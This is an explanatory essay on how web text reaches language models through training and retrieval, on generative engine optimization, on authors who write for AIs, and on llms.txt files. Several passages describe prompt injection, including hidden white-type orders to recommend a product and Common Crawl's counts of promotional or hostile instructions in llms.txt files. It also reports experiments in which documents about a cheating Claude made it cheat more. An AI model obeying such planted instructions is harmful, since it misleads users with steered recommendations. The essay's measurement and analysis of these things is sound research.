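# Writing arguments for language models to read, and how models should weigh them

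## How an author's text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numerical settings (its parameters) that developers adjust by training it on a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use such a model through a chat window, and they can search the web before answering. Some authors now write with these models in mind as readers. They add statistics and quotations hoping models will repeat them, publish files that summarise a website for machines, and describe their own pages as expert or verified. How much any of this should influence a model is a question about evidence, and it helps to know first how a page reaches the model.

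A generative engine searches for documents and has a language model write an answer from them, often with citations. Changing a page so that these engines retrieve, cite or repeat it more often is usually called generative engine optimization (GEO), a name that Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GEO*.

### Training and retrieval

A text can influence a model in two ways, the first of which is through training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and software adjusts the model's parameters slightly each time to make the correct piece more likely. The text leaves behind a slight change in the parameters rather than a stored copy, and that change is blended with the changes from every other document. It can affect any answer the model gives from then on.

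In retrieval, the engine looks up documents for one question and places passages from them in the context, the text the model reads when it answers. This does not change the model's parameters, and the next user's question starts with a fresh context.

OpenAI runs a separate crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, for each route. GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, while OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. Site owners can allow one and block the other in robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch. If they allow both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

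Text learned in training affects a model's answers even when search is available. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 90 days of answers to commercial questions. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not, no cited page named the brand. Memory is the most likely explanation for most of these mentions, but it probably accounts for less than the full 46%, because an engine can also draw on pages that it retrieves and does not cite.

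What a model absorbed in training also affects which pages it later finds. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT, with search disabled, which brands it would recommend for each question. ChatGPT included a brand's name in its search queries in 67% of cases where the model had named that brand in its answer, and in 11% of cases where it hadn't.

### From a question to a citation

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the retrieval route as a chain of stages, each involving chance. A page can drop out at any stage.

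A model can find a text through web search only if it runs a search, and often it doesn't. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of four assistants and found that ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its replies. When they then sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat ran a search on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The companies' instructions to their models explain some of this difference. The older o4-mini ran a search on 634 prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's, which is still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

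How often a model searches also depends on the questions it is asked. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) analysed 602 test prompts, and ChatGPT searched for almost all of them. Because researchers composed the prompts, that rate is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT searches in ordinary use.

Crawling and indexing happen before a user asks a question. Google's AI features can show a page only if it is in Google's search index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short extract. OpenAI excludes sites that block its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, from ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links. Software must also pull usable text from the page, which *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists as a separate step. Any text lost at this step never reaches the model.

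When retrieving text, the engine rarely searches for the user's own words. Google uses a method it calls query fan-out, in which a question about a lawn full of weeds may become several searches, including one for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Chen and Koudas replayed 651 questions through ChatGPT's programming interface and saw about four queries per question, which kept 43% of the question's words. Queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%, so an author can't write to match a fixed query.

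Many engines then match these queries against passages rather than whole pages, as the experimental engine in *SAGEO Arena* (2026) does. ChatGPT's ranking follows similarity in meaning more than shared words, though Chen and Koudas found that neither explains much of the order. A high Google ranking doesn't help much either, since 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

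Reranking scores the candidates again to put them in order and determines which ones the model sees. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first and 3.5% of those it had ranked 11th to 20th.

In the standard design that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the surviving passages go into the context, typically with their source, address and date. Their order can affect which ones a model cites. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in eight different orders. The small model behind ChatGPT cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

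An answer can cite a page and use almost nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish selection, in which the answer cites a page, from absorption, in which the page supplies facts, wording or structure to the answer. They score absorption by how often and how early the answer refers to the page, how many paragraphs draw on it, and how similar the two texts are. ChatGPT cited fewer pages per prompt than Perplexity (6.9 versus 16.4), but its average score per page was about four times higher. The score measures resemblance, though, which can arise because both texts repeat common knowledge. Martinez would prefer to generate the answer with and without the page and compare the results.

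Assistants also absorb material from pages they don't cite. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and found that between 14% and 53% of the claims, depending on the assistant and the setting, were supported by pages that the engine had retrieved but not cited.

### Why a well-cited page can stay invisible

Martinez condenses the chain into an identity, where the upright bar means "given that":

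Pr(cited) = Pr(search on) × Pr(retrieved | search on) × Pr(cited | retrieved)

This identity holds exactly as long as the engine cites only pages it has retrieved. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 addresses cited by ChatGPT and found every one among the search results. Amani and colleagues found that up to about 5% of citations on some assistants came from elsewhere, presumably from the model's memory, so the identity is a close approximation for those assistants.

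Suppose 1,000 people ask which water filter removes lead, and a small manufacturer has an excellent page on the subject. The engine runs a search for 400 of them, retrieves the page in 2% of those cases (eight), and cites it in 90% of the eight. The manufacturer therefore appears as a source in about seven of the 1,000 answers. These numbers are invented, and the table varies them.

| Case | Search on | Retrieved, given search | Cited, given retrieval | Citations per 1,000 answers |
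|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page as it stands | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| Certain citation once retrieved | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| Retrieval twice as frequent | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 14.4 |
| Certain citation, but retrieval half as frequent | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| A mediocre rival that the engine finds easily | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20.0 |

Perfecting the page for the model gains the manufacturer less than one citation per 1,000 answers, and if the rewriting makes the page harder to find, the manufacturer ends up worse off. The rival gets more citations even though the engine passes over its page nine times out of ten. Most GEO experiments give the page directly to a model, so they measure only the last factor.

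The three rates have to come from the same questions on the same engine and include answers without citations. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) got at least one citation in only 42.2% of their repeated ChatGPT runs. Martinez treats the other 57.8% as runs without a search, which goes slightly beyond the data, since an engine can search and cite nothing. Either way, a "share of citations" computed from the 42.2% alone would overstate how often users see a source.

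The identity also leaves out memory. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, writing for a company that tracks brands in AI answers, adds the missing path. In simplified form:

Pr(named) = Pr(search off) × Pr(named | search off) + Pr(search on) × Pr(named | search on)

If the model names the filter's brand from memory in 30% of the 600 answers it writes without searching, those answers alone contain 180 mentions of the brand, compared with seven citations of the page.

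### What an author can change

The filter's manufacturer can change four things about her page. She can change the content, either by running a new laboratory test and reporting the result or by making a result up. She can change the wording and layout, for example by moving the same figure into the first paragraph or putting it in a table. She can change how the page describes itself, by adding "expert-reviewed" or "updated this week". And she can add instructions to the model, such as telling it to recommend her filter above all others, perhaps in white type that no human visitor will notice.

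These differ in what they offer a careful reader. Content is true or false, and a reader may be able to check it against other sources. Wording doesn't change the facts, but it can make a passage easier to find and quote. A self-description is a claim about how good the evidence is, and it takes only one sentence to write. An order to the model, usually called prompt injection, contains no information about lead.

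Martinez points out that helpful rewriting and hidden instructions both seek visibility through the same channel, so that goal cannot distinguish honest work from manipulation. The survey's criteria are whether the rewriting preserves the facts, whether the evidence can be checked, whether the document informs the reader or commands the model, and whether the author discloses any commercial interest. Invented laboratory results and hidden instructions both fail these criteria.

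Real edits do not always fit one category. Of the nine kinds of rewriting that Aggarwal and colleagues tried, improving a page's fluency changes only its wording, while adding statistics changes its content. Making the tone more authoritative is harder to classify, because confident prose suggests that the writer is an expert without saying so directly.

Self-descriptions are metadata, which is information about a text rather than in it. Self-asserted metadata rests only on the author's word, like a box on the filter page that reads "reviewed by a toxicologist". Attested metadata comes from someone other than the author or can be checked, such as the number of other websites that link to the page. The distinction is about who stands behind the information, not whether it is true, since a toxicologist may really have reviewed the page and links can be bought. The claim in the box becomes attested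 once the toxicologist confirms the review on her own site, because a false claim would then need her cooperation.

Search engines do not always separate information they have verified from information the author supplied. When an engine adds a passage to a model's context, it includes the page's web address and date, both as text. The engine has verified the address by fetching the page from there, but the date may be only what the author typed.

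### What a model believes

A page can change a model's answer to one question without changing what the model believes. Here, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true across many differently worded questions and uses it in its reasoning. This use of "believes" implies nothing about inner experience.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, among them patients who might have kidney disease, and put 16 differently worded prompts to the model about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions they assume

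logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b × logit(z), with b above zero,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and each prompt has its own a and b. A higher belief must therefore make "yes" more likely on every prompt. They estimated z from one group of responses and predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weak models did much worse. For the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power, so a rough measurement is cheap.

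Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the model (the parameters) from an instance (the parameters plus a particular context). They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in the answers was due to which reasoning was in the context. Retrieval can thus change an instance's belief without changing the model's.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a stricter standard for claims they tried to implant in a model, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when 350°F is normal. They checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether the model kept to the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activity to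 see whether the activity for the claim resembled that for true statements.

Claims placed in the prompt passed the practical tasks but often failed in the debate, and the probes could still distinguish them from real knowledge. Training on documents often produced claims that held up. The prompts were instructions designed to be as persuasive as possible, so they are only loosely comparable to retrieved web pages. The result does, however, show how text in the context can control what a model writes without changing what it believes.

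## Why some authors write for models, and the case against it

Authors who say they write for language models mostly hope to influence training, because training could change what a model believes, not just what it writes in one answer. They have published their motives and arguments, but few have measured whether the practice works.

### What Cowen and Gwern hope to gain

The best-known case for writing for models is economist Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025). He argues that models still have things to learn, and that anyone who dislikes a model's view of a topic can publish something to change it. He uses language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects other people to follow, so persuading a model even slightly would extend an author's influence. He also advises being nice to models, because they learn human norms of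 reciprocity in training and may favour people who treat them as important, much as scholars tend to cite those who cite them. He admits that this is conjecture. His last reason is to be remembered, since a model that has taken in most of a person's writing could tell that person's great-grandchildren what their ancestor thought.

Cowen acts on this advice. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written his last book mostly for AIs, and that the next one, which would be free, was even more for them. He has also blogged about unremarkable parts of his childhood so that future AI systems can write a good biography of him, according to a New Yorker article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025).

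The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the argument before Cowen did. Cowen mainly hopes to reach people through models, while Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, wants to shape the models themselves. He would pay to have his website included in training data, and he publishes his source code with many explanations and examples so that future models will suit the way he works. He thinks this is well worth the effort, because a little writing gets every AI company to make its models more useful to him. Early text may have more influence, because later models may learn partly from what earlier ones generate.

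Gwern also recommends writing under one stable name. He reports that models can identify his anonymous comments and that a "Gwern" character sometimes appears in conversations with them as a mentor. These anecdotes suggest that models learn something about a much-discussed writer, but they don't show how much of it comes from his own pages and how much from what others wrote about him.

His case depends heavily on whether early influence grows or fades. Dan Kagan-Kans describes both possibilities in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, 2025), an essay about people who write for AI. Each new model might amplify ideas it inherited from the last, or models might rely less on human text as they get better at reasoning. In the second case, the AI safety researcher Adam Scholl told Kagan-Kans, human writers would have a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

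### The practical advice

Much of the advice is about making text easy for models to access. Cowen tells authors to make their work free to read. Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, adds that they should publish more and avoid pages that have to run a program to display their text, since crawlers may miss it. He wouldn't otherwise change how he writes.

Others do change their writing. Kagan-Kans reports that public relations firms recommend a clear structure, a statement of purpose and as many headings as possible. He also reports Cowen's view that authors can leave out the background a human newcomer would need, because the model already knows it. Leaving it out may suit training, but it could hurt retrieval, because a passage that never explains its subject is harder to match to a query.

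The literary critic who writes The Common Reader asked ChatGPT how a critic should write for AI. ChatGPT recommended explicit claims tied to evidence, stable identifiers and summaries that are easy to extract. This is sensible advice for any archive, but a model has no record of which pages influenced its training, so its answer is weak evidence about what works.

Goedecke rejects Cowen's advice to be nice. He argues that flattering a model works no better than flattering Google to raise a page's search ranking, because models don't decide what to learn from their training data. In his view, an idea's influence depends on how much of the data expresses it and how well it fits the model's overall personality.

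Goedecke is right that training treats friendly and unfriendly passages alike, but Cowen's conjecture is about whose ideas a model chooses to mention after training. Neither of them offers a test, but one could train a model on articles by invented authors, identical except that half of them praise AI, and then ask it which authors to read. Even if the praise worked, it would not be evidence of whether the author was right.

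### Alexander's dilemma

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to this movement in *Writing For The AIs*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025. He separates three aims: passing on knowledge, persuading models of one's beliefs, and giving them enough material to simulate the author.

Alexander has little objection to passing on knowledge through AI. ChatGPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts, and he would be happy for it to send the next thousand people there. He expects his posts to be useful in this way for only a few years, until models can review the evidence on a topic as well as he can. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that models would catch up so easily, because good explainers draw on experience that nobody has written down. Alexander has no practical objection to being simulated, but the idea repels him. AI imitations of his style reproduce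 the quirks he hates most, and he isn't sure that a copy built from his writing would be him.

His main argument is about persuading models. He imagines writing a good essay for atheism and asks whether it would make future models more likely to be atheists.

1. Developers train a model further after it has learned from the web. On a subject as sensitive as religion they will train it to be neutral, and even if they don't, the other behaviour they train will pull its religious opinions along.
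2. Suppose this later training doesn't settle the matter, and the model holds something like a weighted average of the opinions in its training data. One essay then disappears among thousands of years of religious writing. Only someone who publishes on an enormous scale has any effect.
3. Suppose instead that the model works the question out for itself. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would think well beyond anything the essay could add.
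4. Writing to persuade models therefore pays only in some middle ground, where a good essay outweighs a mass of bad comments and the model still has something to learn from it. Alexander asks what theory of AI would put models there.

### Does later training override the text?

Alexander had made the argument about later training before, in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which he co-wrote. The post responds to the worry that stories about evil AI will teach models to be evil. It points out that Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about them. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more on a hard task, and further training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced the effect.

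A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model predicts. For one model, they added roughly 7.5 million generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then described such situations to each model and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with them did so 9% of the time. After both models received the same further training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

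So the effects of text from early training can survive later training. The later training in this experiment mostly targeted misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not the power-seeking and deception in the test questions. Alexander could fairly reply that developers would target religion directly. But they can't target every topic, and few would train a model to have a particular view on which water filter removes lead.

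The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Tice and colleagues trained another model on a similar number of documents about AI systems behaving badly, which raised its rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. But after the later training, this model behaved better than the one trained without the extra documents.

### Does one essay drown?

The averaging case is easy to put into numbers. If a model's position is the plain average of N documents, then k new documents that agree with each other move it by

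k / (N + k)

of the distance to their position. With a million documents on religion, one essay moves the model about a millionth of the way, and 5,000 novels move it half a percent. On a question that only 200 documents discuss, a single essay also moves it half a percent. The essay drowns because the subject is crowded, and Alexander chose one of the most crowded subjects there is.

Real models don't simply average their training text. Tice and colleagues used a filter that classed about 46.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens in their main training data as discussion of AI or of hostile non-human characters. They added 5 billion tokens of documents about either good or bad behaviour, which made up about a tenth of the combined text on these subjects. Simple averaging would have lowered the rate of bad choices to about 41% with the documents about good behaviour and raised it to about 50%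 with those about bad behaviour. The measured rates were 9% and 51%. A text's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its influence, although we can infer little about one essay's effect from an experiment with millions of documents.

Alexander and his co-authors had remarked that if stories could make AI behave badly, stories about good AI would solve the problem. Alexander thought he was joking, but he later gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce such novels, according to the grant announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025). Silverbook released 5,000 novels in *Silicon Morality Plays*, in which an AI retells out-of-copyright plots. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a helpful AI companion.

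The project's second progress report, *Special Persona Training*, describes a test of 40,000 more stories about benevolent angelic beings, with a prompt telling the model that it was one of these beings. The results were mildly positive, but the stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive statements that such beings are always good. If that holds more widely, repetition works better for people who publish in bulk, and a carefully written essay has no advantage.

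An essay can also lead other people to write thousands of documents about its ideas, but only if it first persuades human readers. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era*, Andrew Richmond argues that Cowen affects what models write because huge numbers of people cite and debate him, and that Cowen's own text contributes little. Goedecke gives the example of "glue work", a term that Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded work of coordinating a team. GPT-5 uses it as soon as someone asks about coordination, and far more people have discussed the idea than have read the original.

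### Does a capable model need the essay?

One of Alexander's readers asked whether he had made an argument against all writing. Alexander answered that people are not superintelligent and haven't read everything, so an essay can give them an argument they would otherwise have missed. As other readers replied, the same is true of any model short of superintelligence. Another reader described an intermediate case, an AI that is very good at recognising good arguments but worse at inventing them.

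Let a be the chance that a model would think of an argument unaided, and g the chance that it accepts the argument once it has considered it. Without the essay the model ends up accepting the argument with probability a × g, and with the essay g. The essay therefore adds

g × (1 − a).

The essay adds 72 percentage points if a is 0.1 and g is 0.8, but only about five if both are 0.95. For Alexander's superintelligence, a is close to 1, so the essay adds almost nothing. As models improve, a rises and new arguments can add less.

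This objection applies to arguments but not to observations. A model cannot work out by reasoning how much lead a filter removed in a laboratory test if nobody published the result. An author who ran the test, interviewed a witness or remembers a meeting has information that even a very capable model would have to get from her, though it would still need a reason to believe her.

### Where the middle ground could lie

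Writing for models may make a difference on questions that few people have written about, because each document has less competition there. Researchers call the extreme case a data void, and someone who makes things up can fill it just as easily. New observations may also make a difference, as may new arguments that models can recognise but rarely produce.

Retrieval avoids much of the dilemma. When ChatGPT answers from search results, a page competes with a few dozen others rather than with everything ever written, and the model's later training doesn't stop it from using a fact it has just read. The referrals to Alexander's old posts may already come from retrieval. But a retrieved page influences only that answer, so retrieval can provide the audience Cowen wants but not the lasting effect on the model that Gwern wants.

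An experiment could show whether training has a middle ground too. Researchers could collect a thousand essays on unrelated questions, include a random half in a model's training data, and put the model through its usual later training. Some models would instead get a badly argued version of each included essay, with the same length and conclusion. The researchers would then ask differently worded questions about all thousand topics and compare the two halves. If models average what they read, the bad version should work as well as the original, and both should matter less on crowded topics. If models rely on their own reasoning, neither version should matter where a model can already produce the argument. If there is a middle ground, the good essay should have more effect than the bad one, especially where the model accepts the argument but seldom comes up with it.

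Researchers can estimate a and g beforehand without training, by asking the model for arguments many times and then showing it the essay. They may not need to train from scratch either, since Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding documents only in the last tenth of training.

### Should an author try?

Alexander also doubts that he should influence models this way even if he could. He describes a liberal bargain in which people share some basic values, such as freedom and fairness, and build their own ways of life on top of them. An AI that consults simulated people about their values must already have the shared ones, so he would have nothing to add. His other values are, by definition, ones he shouldn't impose on others. He wonders how far he wants his "dead hand" to reach into his descendants' lives.

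The philosopher Craig Warmke, whom Daily Nous quotes, thinks an author who believes her writing is true should want models to learn from it, for everyone's benefit. Kagan-Kans compares writing for AI to voting, which people consider worthwhile even though one vote rarely matters. Alexander had wondered whether an author could cast such a vote as well with a short list of moral opinions as with a whole writing career.

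His worry seems strongest where the method works by sheer volume. A reader can examine and reject the reasons in an essay, and can check a test result. Thousands of novels with a kindly robot in each contain neither reasons nor test results, so any change they cause in a model isn't based on evidence.

Alexander once spent half an hour trying to talk someone with good connections at major companies out of training an AI on great works of literature and ethics. He explained in the comments that a model trained on the Bible might take the command to kill idolaters seriously, learn to pretend that modern liberal views come from the text, or blend the Bible with other scriptures with unpredictable results. The man decided to go ahead and invited Alexander to recommend a book, but Alexander couldn't think of one.

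## Files and markup that sites publish for models

An author who wants to reach models can publish a file that summarises her website for software, or put labels in a page's code that name its author and state its claims. In both cases the site is describing itself, so the description's value depends on what a reader can check.

### Howard's proposal

The best-known format is llms.txt. Howard (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed it in */llms.txt* because anyone who wants a model to answer questions about a website has to guess which material to give it. All the site's pages together may be too much, and the most useful explanation may be on another site. Howard suggested that each site list what a model should read, because "site authors know best".

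The file uses Markdown, which is plain text with a few symbols to mark headings and links. The water filter manufacturer could publish this one:

    # Brook Filters

    > Brook makes kitchen water filters and publishes laboratory results for each model.

    The K2 replaced the K1 in 2025. K1 cartridges do not fit the K2.

    ## Test results

    - [Lead](/tests/lead.md): How much lead the K2 removes, with the laboratory's report

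    ## Optional

    - [Company history](/history.md)

The specification requires only the first line, which names the site. The summary after the ">" sign, the free text below it and the sections of links are optional. Each link can have a note explaining where it leads. A model can skip the links under "Optional" when space is short.

In August 2026 Howard published a second version, *The /llms.txt file, v2*. He notes that web pages surround their information with menus, advertising and program code that software has trouble removing, and that most sites are still too long for a model's context. He therefore expects agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps, to consult the file when they need something and follow only the relevant links. He reports that models use the file mainly while answering rather than in training, as he had expected. It is used most in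 software documentation, where coding agents look up how to use a library.

The second version left the format almost unchanged. Howard writes in *Changes* (2026), his notes on the revision, that the most common request was for a way to find the file without guessing its address. A page can now link to the llms.txt file that covers it and to its own Markdown version. Each file covers the pages under its path, so a company can publish one for its documentation alone. The revision also dropped a tool that expanded the file into one long text for a model and that left out the "Optional" links when space was short.

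Howard's premise holds for some of what these files contain. The manufacturer does know best which page has the results for lead and which cartridges fit. She also has the most to gain from calling the K2 the best filter on the market, and she can do that in the summary. */llms.txt*, specification.website's guide for web developers, advises against putting marketing copy in the summary because models will quote it, but a less scrupulous owner would see that as a reason to include it.

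### What the files contain

The largest study of the files themselves is Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web, requested llms.txt from a random sample of about five million hosts it had recently fetched without problems. It also requested a longer companion file, llms-full.txt, from a smaller sample. About 70% of the requests found nothing at that address. Another 519,484 servers sent a web page instead, and 136,578 sent their robots.txt. After discarding 14,191 empty files, Common Crawl had 584,107 to analyse.

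Common Crawl classed 68% of these files as generated from a template. Some generators put their names in the files they produce. To find files from the others, Common Crawl removed the titles, summaries, links and numbers from each file and looked for files whose remaining text was identical. Wix, a service for building websites, generated 41% of all the files, and two of its templates account for 30%. Wix also inserts a line that directs agents to a programming interface they can call instead of reading the pages. Chatbots generated at least 1.4% of the files, and many of those still had a placeholder where the company's name should be.

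Half of the files (49.9%) had the complete structure: a title, a summary and sections of links. Only a third had notes explaining the links, and 23% had no links at all. The main generators produce very different files, as Common Crawl's figures show:

| Generator | Files | Share with a summary | Median number of links | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wix | 241,448 | 94.5% | 3 | 719 |
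| All in One SEO | 73,136 | 0% | 138 | 8,772 |
| Yoast | 40,509 | 82.3% | 21 | 729 |
| GoDaddy (parked domains) | 14,711 | 100% | 0 | 148 |
| Not identified | 197,612 | 63.5% | 11 | 1,000 |

All in One SEO, an add-on for the WordPress publishing system, generates long lists of pages with no summary, which is close to what a site's ordinary index already provides. GoDaddy's files come from parked domains, which are registered addresses with no website, and each contains a short sales pitch for the address. Common Crawl remarks that it could not write a structural test that this pitch would fail. A file without links lacks the complete structure, but it is still valid because the specification requires only a title.

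These results weaken the case for trusting the files as an expert's selection. Howard's argument relied on the author's knowledge of her own site, which a file generated from a template doesn't reflect. A model that gave extra weight to pages with a well-formed llms.txt would mostly be favoring sites whose owners chose a website builder that generates the file.

### Access rules in the wrong file

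The name llms.txt resembles robots.txt, but the file does not control access. Whether a site lists a page in llms.txt has no effect on whether crawlers may fetch it.

Many site owners seem to think llms.txt can set rules for crawlers. Common Crawl found policy language in 6.6% of the files, including limits on how often crawlers may visit, copyright notices and demands for citation. In 1,570 files, the owner named a particular crawler. Thirty-two files listed Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, as blocked, but none of the 31 sites whose robots.txt Common Crawl could check blocked it from the whole site. Eleven excluded it from a few pages, such as a jobs page, and five explicitly allowed it. The llms.txt on proform.com lists CCBot among the blocked crawlers in a section on the site's "robots.txt status as of June 2026", but the site's robots.txt allows it.

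In this case a reader can check a site's description of itself against its actual rule, and all 31 descriptions were wrong. The sample is small, and most of the owners may have wanted to block the crawler and believed they had. Either way, a crawler can find the real rule by fetching robots.txt.

A robots.txt file is also only a request, but the large AI companies have publicly committed to following it. Anthropic has one crawler for training, one for search and one for fetching pages to answer users' questions, and site owners can block each of them in robots.txt. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, its program for fetching pages to answer users' questions. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic began to recognise a machine-readable signal meaning "no AI training". A robots.txt rule that names Anthropic's training crawler takes priority over this signal. OpenAI plans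 to support the signal too, according to Search Engine World.

### Attempts to steer the model

Site owners write llms.txt for machines to read, so it is an obvious place for prompt injection. Common Crawl found 3,793 files with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages. Another 102, about one in 5,700, contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention competitors. Its search also flagged ten files as outright attacks on the model. Staff read all ten and found six false alarms, including an engineer's explanation of how language models work. The four real ones were a security researcher's labelled test, a joke about crawler logs, a request that the model become a catgirl, and an order to bark like a dog.

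Common Crawl searched for particular phrases, so it will have missed orders that were worded differently. The method can also overcount. Its first search for gambling sites flagged appointment slots and Frederiksborg Slot, a Danish castle, and correcting such errors cut the rate from 2.0% to 1.0%. The steering figures also leave out ordinary self-praise. A summary that describes a product as the market leader contains no order to the model, so it wouldn't count as promotional.

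The numbers are low because of what site owners and vendors have chosen to do so far, and those numbers could change quickly. Wix's two most common templates account for about 178,000 files. If Wix added one steering sentence to both templates, it would appear on more sites than all those where Common Crawl found steering.

### How many sites publish the file

Published adoption rates range from under 0.005% to 28%. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found a file on 28% of the 137,210 domains that use web analytics from Ahrefs, a search engine optimization (SEO) tools company. Common Crawl found one on 11.7% of the hosts it sampled. It also cites the Web Almanac's 2025 figure of about 2% and an estimate by the SEO company Sistrix of under 0.005% of all websites.

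The estimates differ mainly because each study counted a different population. Ahrefs's customers care more about search visibility than most site owners do, and Linehan treats her 28% as an upper bound. Common Crawl sampled only hosts it can fetch, while an estimate for all websites includes many that nobody maintains.

*What Is LLMs.txt & Should You Use It?* (Pol, 2025), an article from the SEO company Semrush, reports that the data company NerdyData found only 951 domains with an llms.txt file in July 2025. A year later, Common Crawl had 241,448 of these files from Wix alone. NerdyData may have missed many, but automatic generation by Wix and others has probably increased the number greatly.

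For the same reason, the adoption rate is a poor measure of how many owners decided to write for models. If about two thirds of the files in Common Crawl's sample come from templates, only around 4% of the hosts have a file that doesn't come from a template. That figure is also rough, because some owners deliberately install an add-on that generates the file.

### Who requests it

Publishing the file has little effect if no model's software fetches it. Linehan examined server records for May 2026 and found that 97% of the roughly 38,000 files received no requests at all. The other 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests between them, of which AI companies' crawlers and agents made 19.5%:

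| Type of software | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| AI agents and the services that support them | 10.5% |
| Crawlers collecting training data | 5.3% |
| Assistants opening a page for a user | 2.5% |
| Crawlers for AI search | 1.1% |

AI search crawlers, which matter most to an author hoping for citations, made 233 requests. Ahrefs's own crawlers made ten times as many. Another 12% of requests came from tools that check, catalogue or study llms.txt files. Linehan adds that a program may fetch a file without using it, so these figures are upper limits on real use.

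Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* uses data the company collected from 6,455 sites that AI crawlers had visited. The company makes an add-on that generates llms.txt files. The crawler most likely to request the file did so on fewer than 10% of the sites it visited. Most crawlers that requested it did so only once.

Studies of single sites vary more. Pol reports that four AI crawlers made no visits to the llms.txt on Search Engine Land, a news site related to Semrush, between mid-August and late October 2025. The result for one of the four, Google-Extended, is uninformative because, as Linehan explains, no crawler visits under that name. Site owners only use it in robots.txt to opt out.

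*Which AI actually reads your site?*, by the web developers Klubochkina and Turner (2026), reports about 268,000 requests from agents to their company's site over two months. Most of the programs that fetched llms.txt were not AI assistants. ChatGPT fetched ordinary web pages and almost never Markdown, while the coding agent Claude Code asked for Markdown 76% of the time. It listed Markdown as the preferred format in its page requests, and the server then sent that version. Claude Code therefore didn't need an index file to get the clean text that Howard wants agents to have. The company had also put a hidden note to AI systems in its pages, a technique it had recommended to others, but it could not measure any response.

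These results seem to conflict with Howard's statement in *Changes* that coding agents use the files reliably. Part of the explanation is that agents rarely look for a file unless something points them to it. Linehan found no requests from AI crawlers or agents for llms.txt files that didn't exist, which suggests that they don't check whether a site has one. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) describes a test in which Borysenko gave 15 AI tools a page's URL, three times each. None of them requested the site's llms.txt. The links Howard added in the second version address this weakness, but Linehan's data predate them.

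The kind of site matters too. Linehan looked for the file at the top level of each domain, but documentation often has its own section or address. Her results show that a typical company gains no readers by publishing the file. They are much weaker evidence about whether a programming library would.

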